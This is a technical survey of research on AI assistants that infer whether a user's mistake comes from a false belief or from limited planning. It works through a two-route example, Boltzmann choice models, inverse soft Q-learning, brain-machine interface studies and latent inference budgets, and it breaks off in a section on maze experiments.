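# AI assistants that diagnose users' mistakes: false beliefs or limited computation

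## One mistake, two explanations

An AI assistant that diagnoses mistakes watches what a person does, estimates why they chose badly, and tailors its help to the cause. The person might be steering a robot arm, writing code, playing chess or solving a maze. Two possible causes, false beliefs and limited computation, each have their own line of research. A person with a false belief misunderstands the situation or how their actions work, but may plan perfectly well given that misunderstanding. A person with limited computation understands both but lacks the time, memory or skill to find the best action. Either can lead to the same wrong move, so an observer who sees only that move cannot tell which caused it.

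People show both faults when they meet something new. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded people thinking aloud while they played ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. Across 144 play records, it counted 15 cases in which players accepted a conclusion that contradicted how the game worked. One player believed that a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change, then found that clicking its white endpoint was enough. Players corrected 11 of the 15. The paper also counted 1,002 attempts that missed their intended goal, and players recovered from 916 of them. These counts are a poor guide to how common each cause is, because the missed attempts include both bad plans and clumsy execution, and the count of false conclusions depends on what players happened to say aloud.

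### The parts of a decision

Researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning* builds from four parts. A state is the situation at one moment, such as where the person stands and which doors are shut. An action is something the person can do in that state. The transition function, or dynamics, gives the probability that taking an action in one state leads to a particular next state. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and so represents what the person wants. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

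The person has their own internal model of the dynamics, which they may not be able to put into words. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) cites a classic finding that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when judging how thrown objects move, so their judgments are closer to Aristotelian physics than to Newtonian physics. Someone with a simplified model like this can swing a tennis racket in a way that makes sense under that model and still hit the ball into the net.

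A reward is what an action pays now. An action value, or Q-value, is the total reward the person can expect from taking the action now and choosing well afterwards. One can compute it by working backwards from the last step. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, write out the calculation for a planner who is also unsure of the dynamics; once the dynamics are settled it reduces to

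Qₕ(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s, a, s′) + γ × max Qₕ₋₁(s′, a′) ], with Q₀ = 0.

Here s is the state, a the action, T the dynamics and R the reward. The sum runs over every state s′ that the action might lead to, and the maximum over every action a′ available there. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. For each possible next state, the planner adds the reward for that transition and the discounted value of the best action from there, then weights the total by that state's probability.

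The small h is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. With h = 1 it considers only the immediate reward, and with h = 2 it also considers what the first step makes possible. The textbook Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, in its section *Agent Design Space*, calls this the planning horizon. Its example is a dog that turns and runs when its owner calls. The dog acts for a reward a little way off, but plausibly not for one several months away, whereas a person may work now for next year's holiday. The number of look-ahead steps is one measure of a person's planning budget, the amount of search they do before acting.

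T and h enter the calculation separately, and either can be at fault while the other is fine. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) makes the same distinction for artificial agents. A world model predicts how situations change, and a planner uses those predictions to choose actions. Engineers who don't separate the two can't tell whether a failure came from wrong dynamics in the world model or from the planner's search (or from a wrong objective, discussed below).

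### Two routes and three people

Suppose a person must choose between two routes. Route A gives a reward of 2 immediately and ends. Route B gives 0 on the first step, which leads to a door. If the door opens, the second step gives a reward of 10; if it stays shut, the person gets nothing. The door always opens, so with no discounting (γ = 1), A is worth 2 and B is worth 10. The person takes A and appears to have given up a reward of 8.

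User F has a false belief. F plans both steps but gives the door a 0.1 chance of opening, so F values B at 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. Given that belief, A is the right choice. F would switch to B if F believed the door had more than a 0.2 chance of opening, because at 0.2 B is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, the same as A.

User L has limited computation. L knows that the door opens, and would say so if asked, but looks only one step ahead and so compares 2 with 0. Looking one step further would change L's mind.

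User D makes no mistake. D knows about the door and plans both steps, but has a private reason to avoid B, perhaps a promise or a fear of what lies beyond the door. If that reason lowers B's value to D by more than 8, B is worth less than 2 to D and A is the correct choice. An assistant that diagnoses a mistake here wrongly assumes that the listed payoffs cover everything D cares about.

| User | Believed chance that the door opens | Steps looked ahead | Value given to A | Value given to B |
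|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| L | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 2 | below 2, for a private reason |

### Mistakes as noise

Nobody chooses with perfect consistency, so a usable model of behaviour has to leave room for the odd bad choice. The usual way to do this is the noisy-choice model, also called Boltzmann rationality or softmax. Better actions are more probable, in proportion to the exponential of their value:

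P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′)), where the sum runs over all the available actions.

The number β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best. With β = 1, the probability of taking A is about 3 in 10,000 under the true values of 2 and 10. Under either user's own values, A is the likely choice, with a probability of 0.73 for F (values of 2 and 1) and 0.88 for L (values of 2 and 0).

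*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) collects three arguments for the formula: it follows from a well-known axiom of choice theory, it is the least committal distribution (the one with maximum entropy) that matches certain facts about observed behaviour, and it can be derived for an agent who must spend energy to find out which option is best. The formula has mainly been used in inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given a reward function. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) traces inverse reinforcement learning to a 1964 paper by Kalman on recovering an objective from optimal behaviour. Researchers soon adopted this noisy-choice model once they turned to real people, whose behaviour is not optimal.

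Suppose the assistant applies the method to the fork without knowing whether what is behind the door is worth 10 or nothing to the person. It assumes that the person has correct beliefs, plans fully and chooses with noise at β = 1. Under these assumptions, the probability that the person chooses A is about 0.0003 if B is worth 10 and 0.88 if B is worth nothing. A single choice of A therefore favours "this person does not want what is behind the door" by about 2,600 to 1. The assistant has misread both F and L as D. If it then helps the person get what it thinks they want, it will steer them towards A.

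Repetition makes this worse. As long as B is worth more than A, the formula never gives A a probability above one half, whatever the value of β. The model can therefore explain a person who takes A every morning only as choosing at random or preferring A. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) notes that people depart from rationality in systematic ways, and that repeated bad actions distort any inference that assumes noise. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could correctly predict that this person will smoke each day and still be wrong about what they value.

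Evans and his colleagues also worked through a numerical example in which an imaginary diner goes to a donut shop twice and a vegetarian cafe once. Under a model without temptation, the inference is that the diner prefers donuts and the cafe visit was noise. They used a model that allows for temptation, in which a reward seems more valuable up close than it did from a distance. From the same three visits, it gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the cafe, which weakly supports the opposite conclusion.

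Human observers seem to allow for such mistakes easily. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues showed people animations of an agent using single-use keys to collect gems from behind locked doors. In one animation, the agent gets stuck because it spends a key on the first door towards a red gem before fetching two more keys it needs. As soon as that door opened, the 18 observers whose answers counted recognised, on average, that the agent wanted the red gem. The noisy-choice model instead shifted towards a yellow gem, the only one the agent could now reach without a key, because it could not assign the agent a goal that the agent had just made unreachable.

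Simulations point to a similar problem. *Human irrationality* (2021) inferred rewards from the behavior of simulated people with known faults, such as short-sightedness. Assuming Boltzmann noise instead of the real fault made the inferences much worse, both on randomly generated problems and in a driving task. In many cases, assuming the right type of fault but the wrong strength gave much better results. This suggests that it is useful for an assistant to identify the type of fault even if it misjudges the strength. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) reports that in some environments the Boltzmann model predicts people's actions no better than a random baseline.

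Still, the noise model has a serious defence, because β doesn't have to be fixed at 1. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* found that a noisy-choice model with a β learned for the person can approximate many known systematic biases, and that rewards inferred with it are more accurate. At the fork, for example, if β is 0.1 instead of 1, a single choice of A favours "worth nothing" over "worth 10" by less than 2 to 1, and the assistant no longer jumps to a conclusion. In a second experiment by Alanqary and her colleagues, which used lettered blocks, the noisy-choice model also did well, even on short-sighted plans. They suspect this is because planning mistakes that take only a move or two to undo can easily look like slips.

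So a well-fitted β may be enough for an assistant that only has to guess what people want. It is much less useful to an assistant that has to choose a form of help, because a low β is compatible with F, with L and with plain carelessness. Reinterpreting β as mental effort, as the energy derivation suggests, doesn't help much either. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, object that the probability of an action in the formula depends on its true value and not on how hard that value was to find. They imagine an agent in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one. The agent goes for the orange star when the way there is easy to work out, but settles for the blue star when finding the way takes a harder search, even though the best path is no longer than before. Because the formula uses only the values, it must give the same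 probabilities in both mazes.

The alternative is to model the fault itself. Reddy and his colleagues keep the noisy-choice formula but compute its values from the user's internal model, which they estimate from behaviour. Jacob and his colleagues estimate how long the user searches before acting. The first approach suits F and the second suits L.

### Faults that resemble these two

F has a false belief about the dynamics, namely that doors of this make usually jam. Another person might know that such doors open at a push but think that somebody bolted this one in the morning. This false belief about the present situation can produce the same 0.1, the same value of 1 for B and the same choice of A. F's error will recur at every such door, however, whereas the other person's may last only the day. Evans and his colleagues model beliefs about the situation, such as those of a diner who may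 not know that the noodle shop is closed, while Reddy and his colleagues model beliefs about the dynamics.

Limited memory can cause a false belief, in which case the two explanations are compatible. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) gives the everyday example of a misplaced phone. The owner forgets where they last used it, forms a wrong belief about where it is, and plans a search that makes sense given that belief. An assistant could correct this particular belief or compensate for the owner's limited memory in general.

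In a slip of execution, a person has the right picture and the right plan but carries the plan out wrongly, as when someone means to take B and presses the wrong button. Alanqary and her colleagues distinguish such slips from short-sighted plans and from muddled goals (someone spelling "fiery" as "firey"). To show how an observer might tell a slip from a bad plan, they use the example of someone who leaves home without their keys. A person who turns back after one step has probably just made a false move, while one who first walks all the way to the bus stop more likely failed to plan. The noisy-choice model works best on slips. On the gem animations that contained only slips, models with only action noise matched the human observers slightly better than the full model did.

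### What the assistant can do about it

An assistant can help in roughly three ways. It can give information, stating a fact about the world, such as "that door opens," and leaving the planning to the user. It can give computed advice, which shares a result of planning, such as an action worth considering ("look at what comes after the first step of B"). Or it can act for the user. In command correction, it carries out a different command from the one the user gave, to bring about the result the user expected. In an override, it aims at a different result from the one the user chose.

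The cause of the mistake seems to determine which help to give. F needs the fact about the door and can do the rest alone. L already has that fact, so repeating it wouldn't help, but a pointer to the second step would. Similarly, Jacob and his colleagues suggest that an assistant could use the maze-walker's budget to offer a targeted hint at the start, "move right". For people with failing memory, Zhu and his colleagues propose a similar division, with a light reminder where that is enough and direct advice on what to do where the memory loss is severe.

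For a single choice, the assistant could partly do without the diagnosis, since "take route B" is good advice for both F and L. But F, who values B at 1, has a reason to reject the advice unless F trusts the assistant more than their own view of the door. Advice also takes effort to check. Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that a sweeping rewrite of a program may be better than a small patch and still help the user less, because it would take too much effort to inspect. The stronger reason for a diagnosis is that it can improve later choices. *Fix the Mind, Not the Move* (Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a novice cook about to boil an egg by microwaving it in its shell. Telling the cook to use a pot prevents the explosion. Explaining that pressure builds up inside a sealed shell prevents it too, and also helps the cook see why a potato should be pierced before it is microwaved.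 The explanation would be wasted on a cook who already knew about pressure but was in too much of a hurry to think it through.

D needs no help, so none of this benefits D. D can ignore a remark about the door or turn down a suggestion with only a little annoyance, but an override would send D through the door anyway.

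## Estimating what the user wrongly believes

Before an assistant can correct F's belief about the door, it has to work out what F believes. It could ask, but someone steering a robot arm has no time to answer questions, so researchers have tried to infer the belief from the person's actions. They assume the person chooses well given their internal model, then look for the model that best explains the observed choices.

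### Scoring a list of candidate beliefs

The simplest version starts from a short list of possible beliefs. Suppose the list has two, that the door has a 0.1 chance of opening and that it has a chance of 1, and the assistant starts out thinking F is equally likely to hold either. F then takes route A. With β = 1, the probability of that choice (its likelihood) is 0.731 if F believes 0.1 and 0.0003 if F believes 1. Bayes' rule multiplies each belief's starting probability, or prior, by its likelihood and rescales the results to sum to 1. The assistant ends up 99.95% sure that F believes 0.1.

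This confidence depends on the prior. If only one person in a thousand distrusted such doors, the same choice would leave the assistant just 69% sure. It also depends on which candidate explanations are on the list. L also takes A, and the assistant would attribute the same false belief to L, because both candidates describe a person who plans fully. The section "Judging which explanation the evidence supports" addresses this problem.

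A single choice reveals little about the size of the error, as a longer list of candidates shows. The table starts from five equally likely candidates. Its last column adds a second choice, in which the reward behind the door rises to 30 and F takes B.

| Believed chance that the door opens | Value of B at a reward of 10 | Probability of taking A at a reward of 10 | Assistant's probability after F takes A | Assistant's probability after F also takes B at a reward of 30 |
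|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.0003 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

After the first choice, the assistant can be confident that F distrusts the door, but it considers a belief of 0 most likely, while F's actual belief is 0.1. The second choice helps because F now values B at 0.1 × 30 = 3, more than A, whereas someone certain that the door is stuck would still prefer A. Neither choice provides much evidence about whether F's belief is 0.1 or 0.2.

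Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths (2012), in *Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions*, used this method to diagnose students' misconceptions. Each candidate is a complete set of dynamics. For each one, the program calculates the action values, turns them into probabilities with the noisy-choice model, and computes how probable the student's whole series of actions would be. The prior can give extra weight to misconceptions known to be common.

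They tested the program on 25 people learning to fly a spaceship with unlabelled buttons. Each button usually moved the ship in one direction or else moved it at random. Between periods of trying the buttons out, participants planned six flights by entering a series of presses, and they could record what they thought each button did. The belief that the program rated most probable matched the one the participant had stated in 73% of flight plans. When the presses fitted several beliefs equally well, the program tended to divide its probability about evenly among them, so an assistant using it could tell when its estimate was uncertain. Their later paper, *Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions* (2015), reports accuracy comparable to that of human observers, so some of the misses probably reflect ambiguous behaviour more than a poor method.

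Rafferty and colleagues also analysed data from 127 students playing a biology game, in which they bought mitochondria and chloroplasts to keep a microbe alive. The program inferred how many of each a student thought best, and these estimates predicted the student's ability on a later test. Students with moderate inferred targets had the highest ability, which makes sense because the microbe needs both parts and any excess wastes resources. This is weaker evidence than the spaceship result, since a program that only identified good players would also predict test scores.

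Rafferty's dissertation, *Applying Probabilistic Models for Knowledge Diagnosis and Educational Game Design*, addresses the ambiguous cases by describing a way to predict, before anyone plays a game, how much players' actions will reveal about what they know. In a concept-learning game, the best designs yielded up to twice as much information as an uninformed design. Raising the reward behind F's door to 30 is a small example of the same idea.

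Knowing what a student believes doesn't guarantee better teaching. The dissertation reports that feedback based on inferred beliefs made learning more efficient in the laboratory. In a later study, *Using inverse planning for personalized feedback* (2016), people improved after completing a feedback activity, but personalising the feedback did not reliably increase their improvement. Feedback on a skill the person was far from mastering did help reliably more than feedback on one they had already mastered.

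The main weakness of a list of candidate beliefs is that it can't contain every possible belief. If the user's actual belief is missing, the assistant will divide its probability among the wrong candidates and may still look confident. The list can be manageable when the beliefs are about a few spaceship buttons, but a belief about the inertia of a robot arm could take any value in a continuous range.

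### Inverse soft Q-learning

Inverse soft Q-learning, a 2018 algorithm by Reddy, Dragan and Levine, searches such a range directly. Much of the later work on assistants that estimate a user's internal model builds on it, although the work on learners and a method for brain-machine interfaces (described below) came earlier.

The assistant needs to know what the user expected to happen. Engineers normally learn dynamics from records of a state, an action and the state that followed, but these records show only what actually happened. The only evidence of the user's expectation is their choice of action, so Reddy and colleagues link the user's internal model to the action values, and the action values to the choices.

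The first link is the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′) ], where V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a′)).

This resembles the calculation of action values in the previous section, except that T is now the user's internal model and V replaces the value of the best next action. V is "soft" because every action contributes to it. For example, V is 10 if the next state offers one action worth 10, and about 10.7 if it offers two. The equation describes someone who will keep choosing noisily and gains a little from having options. At the fork, the second step involves no choice, so F's value for B is still 1.

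The second link is the noisy-choice model with β fixed at 1, so the size of the rewards determines how noisy the choices are. The algorithm measures fit by summing −log P(a | s) over the observed actions, and a lower total means a better fit. F's choice of A adds 0.31 to the total if B has a value of 1, and 8.00 if B has a value of 10.

The algorithm stores Q and T separately, as tables or small neural networks, and adjusts both. Left to improve the fit alone, it could pick any action values that made the user's choices probable, whether or not any internal model would produce them. A penalty prevents this. For every state and action, the algorithm computes δ, the left side of the soft Bellman equation minus the right side, and then minimises

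cost = −Σ log P(a | s) + (ρ / 2) × Σ δ(s, a)².

The number ρ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose ρ = 2, and at some point the algorithm gives B a value of 1 while it still estimates that F believes the door always opens. The right side of the equation is then 10, so δ is −9 and the penalty is 81. Raising B's value to 10 removes the penalty, but F's choice then adds 8.00 to the total being minimised. Lowering the believed chance of the door opening to 0.1 also removes the penalty, and the choice then adds only 0.31. Minimising the total therefore pushes the estimate towards a user who doubts that the door will open.

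With only this one choice as evidence, the estimate would continue past 0.1 to 0, for the same reason that 0 ranked first in the table after one choice. Unlike the list method, the algorithm returns only the best-fitting internal model, without probabilities for the alternatives, so an assistant would need another way to judge how much to trust that model.

The penalty also saves computation, because the algorithm doesn't have to solve the planning problem again for every internal model it tries. When states vary continuously, it can't check the equation everywhere, so it checks a random sample of states and actions. Reddy and colleagues simplify the internal model in such tasks by assuming that the user expects only one outcome from each action. This assumption is reasonable for a moving object, but the simplified model can't represent a belief like F's, that something will happen one time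 in ten.

### Known rewards and several tasks

The algorithm needs to watch the user on tasks whose rewards it already knows. At the fork, the value of B to the user is the chance they think the door will open multiplied by the reward behind it. B is worth 1 to someone who thinks the chance is 0.1 and values the reward at 10, and also to someone who thinks the chance is 1 and values the reward at 1. These two people would behave identically at the fork however often they faced it. If the assistant knows that the reward is 10, only the person who doubts the door will open fits the behavior. Reddy and colleagues note that their algorithm can in principle work with unknown rewards, but in practice this usually makes the correct internal model too hard to find.

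The assistant first watches the user pursue known goals, such as moving a cursor to a marked target, and estimates the user's internal model from this behaviour. It then uses that model to interpret the user's behaviour when the goal is unknown. Each task has its own action values, but all the tasks share one internal model.

A single task isn't enough to identify the user's beliefs, even when its reward is known, because an internal model can fit the user's behaviour without capturing what they believe. Suppose the user is trying to reach one square of a grid and keeps pressing the wrong buttons. A model in which every button leads straight to the target would account for this, since no press would then be a mistake. But that model makes all four buttons equally good, so it gives each a probability of only a quarter. The algorithm can fit the behaviour better with a model in which the buttons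 the user pressed lead to the target and the others lead elsewhere.

One remedy is to observe the user on several tasks. If the user believes that pressing "left" in a certain square jumps to the top corner, they should press it there when the top corner is the target and avoid it when the bottom corner is. A wrong guess about the user's beliefs that explains their behavior for one target will usually fail for the next.

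The other remedy is a prior that keeps the internal model close to the real dynamics. Reddy and colleagues call it an action intent prior. It assumes that the user expects each action to do what some available action really does:

T(s′ | s, a) = Σ T_real(s′ | s, a*) × f(a* | s, a).

Here a is the button the user pressed, a* is the action they meant to take, and f is the probability that someone pressing a means a*. The algorithm now only has to learn f. On the grid, the user may expect a press to cause a move to a neighbouring square, but never a jump across the board.

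This prior suits people who have mixed up the controls. It would exclude F, because no action at the fork actually leads to a shut door. The closest belief it allows is that B does what A does. A user who believed that would value both routes at 2 and take A only half the time.

### What the simulations showed

Reddy and colleagues first tested the algorithm on simulated users, whose internal models they could set and then try to recover. One test used a grid of 49 squares, any of which could be the target, and up to 49 training tasks with 1,000 demonstrations per task. Some simulated users had the four direction buttons mixed up in the same way everywhere. Others had them mixed up in ways that varied across the grid, so that "left" might move them down in the top half and right in the bottom half.

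The estimates became more accurate as the number of tasks grew. A mix-up that was the same everywhere was much easier to recover than one that differed from place to place, presumably because a consistent mistake gives the algorithm many examples of the same error. The action intent prior helped with the consistent mix-up, but its effect on the other kind varied.

A second test involved a continuous range of positions and speeds. The simulated user had to move an object to a target with the arrow keys. The keys controlled acceleration, so the object kept drifting after each press, but the user believed that they controlled velocity and that inertia didn't exist. Without help, the user overshot and circled the target or sent the object off the screen. The algorithm recovered both errors. In its estimate of the user's internal model, velocity did not carry over from one moment to the next and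 each key press moved the object directly.

In the third test, Reddy and colleagues checked whether a good estimate of users' beliefs leads to a better estimate of what they want. They applied a standard inverse reinforcement learning method to demonstrations from users with mixed-up buttons. The method inferred the wrong rewards under the assumption that these users understood the real dynamics, but accurate ones when given the internal model that inverse soft Q-learning had already estimated on other tasks. The researchers measured accuracy by how much true reward a planner collected when it pursued the inferred rewards.

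They also tried a variant of an older algorithm, SERD, which estimates the rewards and the internal model at the same time. It did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage approach. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the two-stage approach first used observations of the user on tasks with known rewards. It is therefore better evidence for collecting such tasks than for choosing one algorithm over the other. Reddy and his colleagues relate the result to the argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine both what people want and how they go wrong.

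Joint estimation can work in some tasks. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) first trains optimal agents across a range of possible task settings, then searches for the settings that best explain the observed behaviour. It recovered both the rewards and the assumed dynamics of a simulated agent. The two evidently affected behaviour in different ways in that task, unlike at the fork.

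All of these results come from simulated users who acted almost optimally under a fixed internal model, as the algorithms assume. They show that the algorithms can find a false belief in such users, but not that real people's mistakes arise this way. The arrow-key test also used 49,000 demonstrations, far more than an assistant could collect from one person.

The internal models were also small. Reddy and colleagues give the limit as seven adjustable numbers in continuous tasks (the arrow-key model has eight), and they expect that larger models would need better ways of ruling out false explanations. For their study of people playing Lunar Lander, described in "Acting for the user and overriding a choice", they estimated probabilities over 100 randomly sampled versions of the game's physics. These versions are again a list of candidates, but one generated at random instead of written by a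 teacher.

### Evidence from brain activity

A brain-machine interface turns recorded brain activity into movements, for example of a computer cursor. It is unusually well suited to studying internal models because the experimenter decides exactly how the activity moves the cursor. *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration* (Golub, Chase and Yu, 2013), published five years before inverse soft Q-learning, estimated an animal's internal model of the cursor's dynamics from its attempts to reach known targets. The estimated model differed from the real dynamics and explained the recorded activity significantly better than the real dynamics did.

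The fuller study is Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*. Two monkeys moved a cursor to targets using the activity of tens of neurons. The interface computed each new cursor state (position and velocity) as

xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + B uₜ + b,

where x is the cursor state, u is the neural activity, and A, B and b are numbers chosen by the experimenter. The researchers assumed that the monkey's internal model had the same form but possibly different numbers.

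The method also has to account for a visual delay. Visual information took 100 milliseconds to affect neural activity in one monkey and 133 milliseconds in the other, so neither could see the cursor's current position. Both still aimed from roughly that position, which suggests that they were predicting the cursor's movement. The method therefore starts from the last position the monkey could have seen, uses a candidate internal model to predict the current one, and searches for the model parameters that make the monkey's commands point straight from the predicted position to the target. The assumption that the monkey aims straight plays the same role here as known rewards do in inverse soft Q-learning.

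Differences between the estimated internal models and the real interface explained about 65% of the cursor's errors on attempts not used for fitting. Many roundabout movements came from commands that would have worked well on a slightly different interface. Yet the monkeys reached nearly every target, usually in less than a second. So a user can do well despite a false belief about the dynamics, and the belief may go unnoticed as long as the resulting errors don't cause failure.

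In one check, Golub and colleagues fitted the internal models to the cursor's movements alone, without the detailed neural activity, and the models no longer explained the errors. Many different patterns of neural activity produce the same cursor movement, and the evidence of a false belief lay in the differences between those patterns. Most assistants likewise see only the user's behaviour, not the neural activity behind it. Reddy's simulations show that behaviour alone can be enough to identify a false belief when it is large and consistent, but subtler errors may be impossible to infer this way.

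### Beliefs that change

Inverse soft Q-learning assumes that the user's internal model stays the same. Reddy and colleagues consider this reasonable for people who have practised with a system and still find it unintuitive. It is a poor assumption for a beginner, whose model can change with experience. The assistant learned most about F's belief when F took B for a reward of 30, but F also saw the door open as a result.

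F's next belief depends on how F learns. F may have thought there was a 0.9 chance that the door was permanently stuck and a 0.1 chance that it worked. Seeing it open once would then raise F's estimate to 1, and F would take B from then on. Or F may have thought that the door opened at random one time in ten. A single success would then change little, and F would go back to A when the reward returned to 10. Both versions of F start with the same 0.1 estimate and see the same thing, so an assistant that knows only that estimate can't predict whether F will need help tomorrow.

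The simplest way to handle a user's changing beliefs is to keep re-estimating them. Golub and colleagues altered the interface partway through a session for one of their monkeys and repeatedly estimated the monkey's internal model from its latest 48 attempts. Across 36 sessions, the estimate moved gradually towards the altered interface, then back once they restored the original. Some mismatch remained at the end of each phase. This approach needs no theory of how the animal learns, but each estimate is an average over the recent past, so it would be slow to change when a user changes their mind after seeing one door open.

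An assistant can react faster if it knows roughly how beliefs change. Zhu and colleagues simulate a user whose beliefs about the present situation get worse through forgetting. The user walks through a T-shaped maze, looks at an object in a side room, and must then go to the end of the maze that has the matching object. At every step, each remembered sighting has a fixed chance of being lost, and the user plans sensibly with whatever memory is left. With a 0.7 chance of loss, the user often forgets before reaching the turn and goes back to look again. If loss is certain, the user guesses without looking.

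The assistant has to estimate both the rate of forgetting and what the user currently remembers. It does this with nested particle filtering, which keeps a collection of possible rates and, for each rate, a collection of possible memories. At every step, the assistant runs all of these forward and gives more weight to the combinations that made the user's latest action likely. The average error in the estimated rate fell by 90% within 45 steps. In one example with a true rate of 0.4, the assistant was uncertain for a while between 0.4 and 0.6, because the two rates often lead to the same actions.

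These results again come from simulations, and the assistant was given the form that forgetting takes and lacked only the rate. Zhu and colleagues also assume that the user understands how the environment works, so their method would track a user who had forgotten which door was open but not one who misunderstood how doors work.

Users can also be wrong about what the assistant knows. *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) studies people teaching a sorting rule to an artificial learner. The learner uses the teacher's choices to estimate what the teacher thinks it knows, then compares this with what it actually knows, which changes with every lesson. If the two differ, the learner tells the teacher which possibility it hasn't yet ruled out.

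Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, go furthest towards tracking changes in a user's beliefs about the dynamics. They estimate people's learning rule from recordings of beginners instead of specifying it in advance. A transformer, a neural network that handles sequences, receives the history of states and actions and outputs the person's next internal model. Training adjusts the network so that these internal models make the person's actions as probable as possible.

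This would normally require far too much computation, because the internal model changes at every step and each change calls for a new plan. Tian and colleagues avoid this by approximating the dynamics as linear and the reward as a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from the goal and the square of the effort. Control theory has a formula for the best action in such problems, so the program can compute the plan directly and work out how a small change in the internal model would alter it. Because of these approximations, the method can represent only fairly simple beliefs.

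Tests of the method used two types of simulated learner. One adjusted its internal model a little after every observation, and the other ignored small surprises. For both types, as the network got better at predicting the learner's actions, its estimates of the learner's internal model also became more accurate. This matters because, with real people, researchers can check only the predicted actions.

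The team then collected data from 12 people steering a robot arm with hand gestures and tested the result on 10 others. The arm behaved as if it were constantly pulled to one side. In the teaching condition, the robot blended its own commands with the person's and exaggerated the pull at first so the person would notice it sooner. Participants' commands were significantly closer to optimal with this teaching than when they practised alone. They didn't report understanding the arm any better, perhaps because each attempt lasted only about a minute.

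The study is encouraging but gives only indirect evidence that the estimated beliefs were accurate. The researchers couldn't observe what participants believed, so they measured the quality of the participants' commands. They also compared the teaching only with no teaching, so a cruder exaggeration that ignored the person's beliefs might have worked just as well.

Tian and colleagues point out further limits. The network needs a lot of data, and it learned one average rule for everybody, though people may learn in different ways. It also depends on people acting almost optimally given what they believe. If someone is short-sighted, the network will adjust its estimates of their beliefs to compensate, and the robot may then influence them in unintended ways.

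## Estimating how far the user plans

To recognise a short-sighted user such as L, the assistant can assume the user's beliefs are correct and estimate how far ahead the user plans. With β = 1, the probability that L chooses route A is 0.881 if L looks one step ahead and 0.0003 if L looks two. If the assistant starts with equal odds on the two, seeing L choose A once makes it 99.96% sure that L looked only one step ahead. It would wrongly draw the same conclusion about F, with the same confidence.

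### A search that stops early

L may not plan equally far every day. The latent inference budget model, which Jacob and colleagues proposed, allows for this. The user searches for a good action, stops at some point, and acts on whatever the search has found so far. The stopping point is the user's planning budget for that decision. The assistant sees only the action, so it adds up the possibilities:

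P(a | s) = Σ p(b) × P(a | s, b), where the sum runs over every budget b.

Here p(b) is how often this user stops at budget b, and P(a | s, b) is the probability that someone who stops there takes action a. We can compute P(a | s, b) with the noisy-choice formula, using values from the unfinished search instead of the true values.

Suppose L takes A on seven mornings out of ten. The best fit is a p(1) of about 0.79 (0.79 × 0.881 gives the observed 0.7), meaning that L looks only one step ahead on roughly four mornings in five. When L takes B, there is a 32% chance that L looked one step ahead and chose B by accident. An assistant using this model would therefore not conclude from one good choice that L had started to plan further.

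The model can also estimate the rewards if many people share them. Chess players, for example, all want to win but differ in how far they search. Jacob and colleagues fit one reward function to everybody and a separate p(b) to each person or group, choosing both to make the observed actions as probable as possible. At the fork, other people's choices of B would suggest that the reward behind the door is worth having, and L's choice of A would then look short-sighted. The same reasoning would be wrong about D, who has a reason to avoid B that nobody else shares.

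### Why testing every budget is cheap

The sum seems to require a separate search for every possible budget. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the user's search is an anytime algorithm, which can stop at any moment and still return an answer. The search produces a series of intermediate results, each of which takes a small, fixed amount of work to compute from the previous one and is enough to choose an action.

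For the action values in "One mistake, two explanations", computing Q₂ requires Q₁, so an assistant that works out what a two-step planner would do at the fork has already worked out what a one-step planner would do. Similarly, a 20-stage search also produces the results for budgets 1 to 19, as long as the assistant records, at each stage, which action the user would choose if they stopped there. This single run takes 20 stages, whereas running all 20 searches from scratch would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210.

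The assistant saves this computation only if the search algorithm builds longer plans from shorter ones, for example by making a five-step plan on the way to a six-step plan. Otherwise, it has to start again for each budget. The designer also has to guess what kind of search people use. Jacob and colleagues used a different kind in each of their three tests.

### Mazes, colours and chess

The first test used simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each worth a different amount. The five agents had planning budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. Each agent considered every position it could reach within its budget and estimated the position's value by averaging the exits' rewards, with more weight on nearby exits. The estimate measured distance in rows and columns and ignored walls, so an agent with a small budget could head for an exit that looked close but took a long detour to reach.

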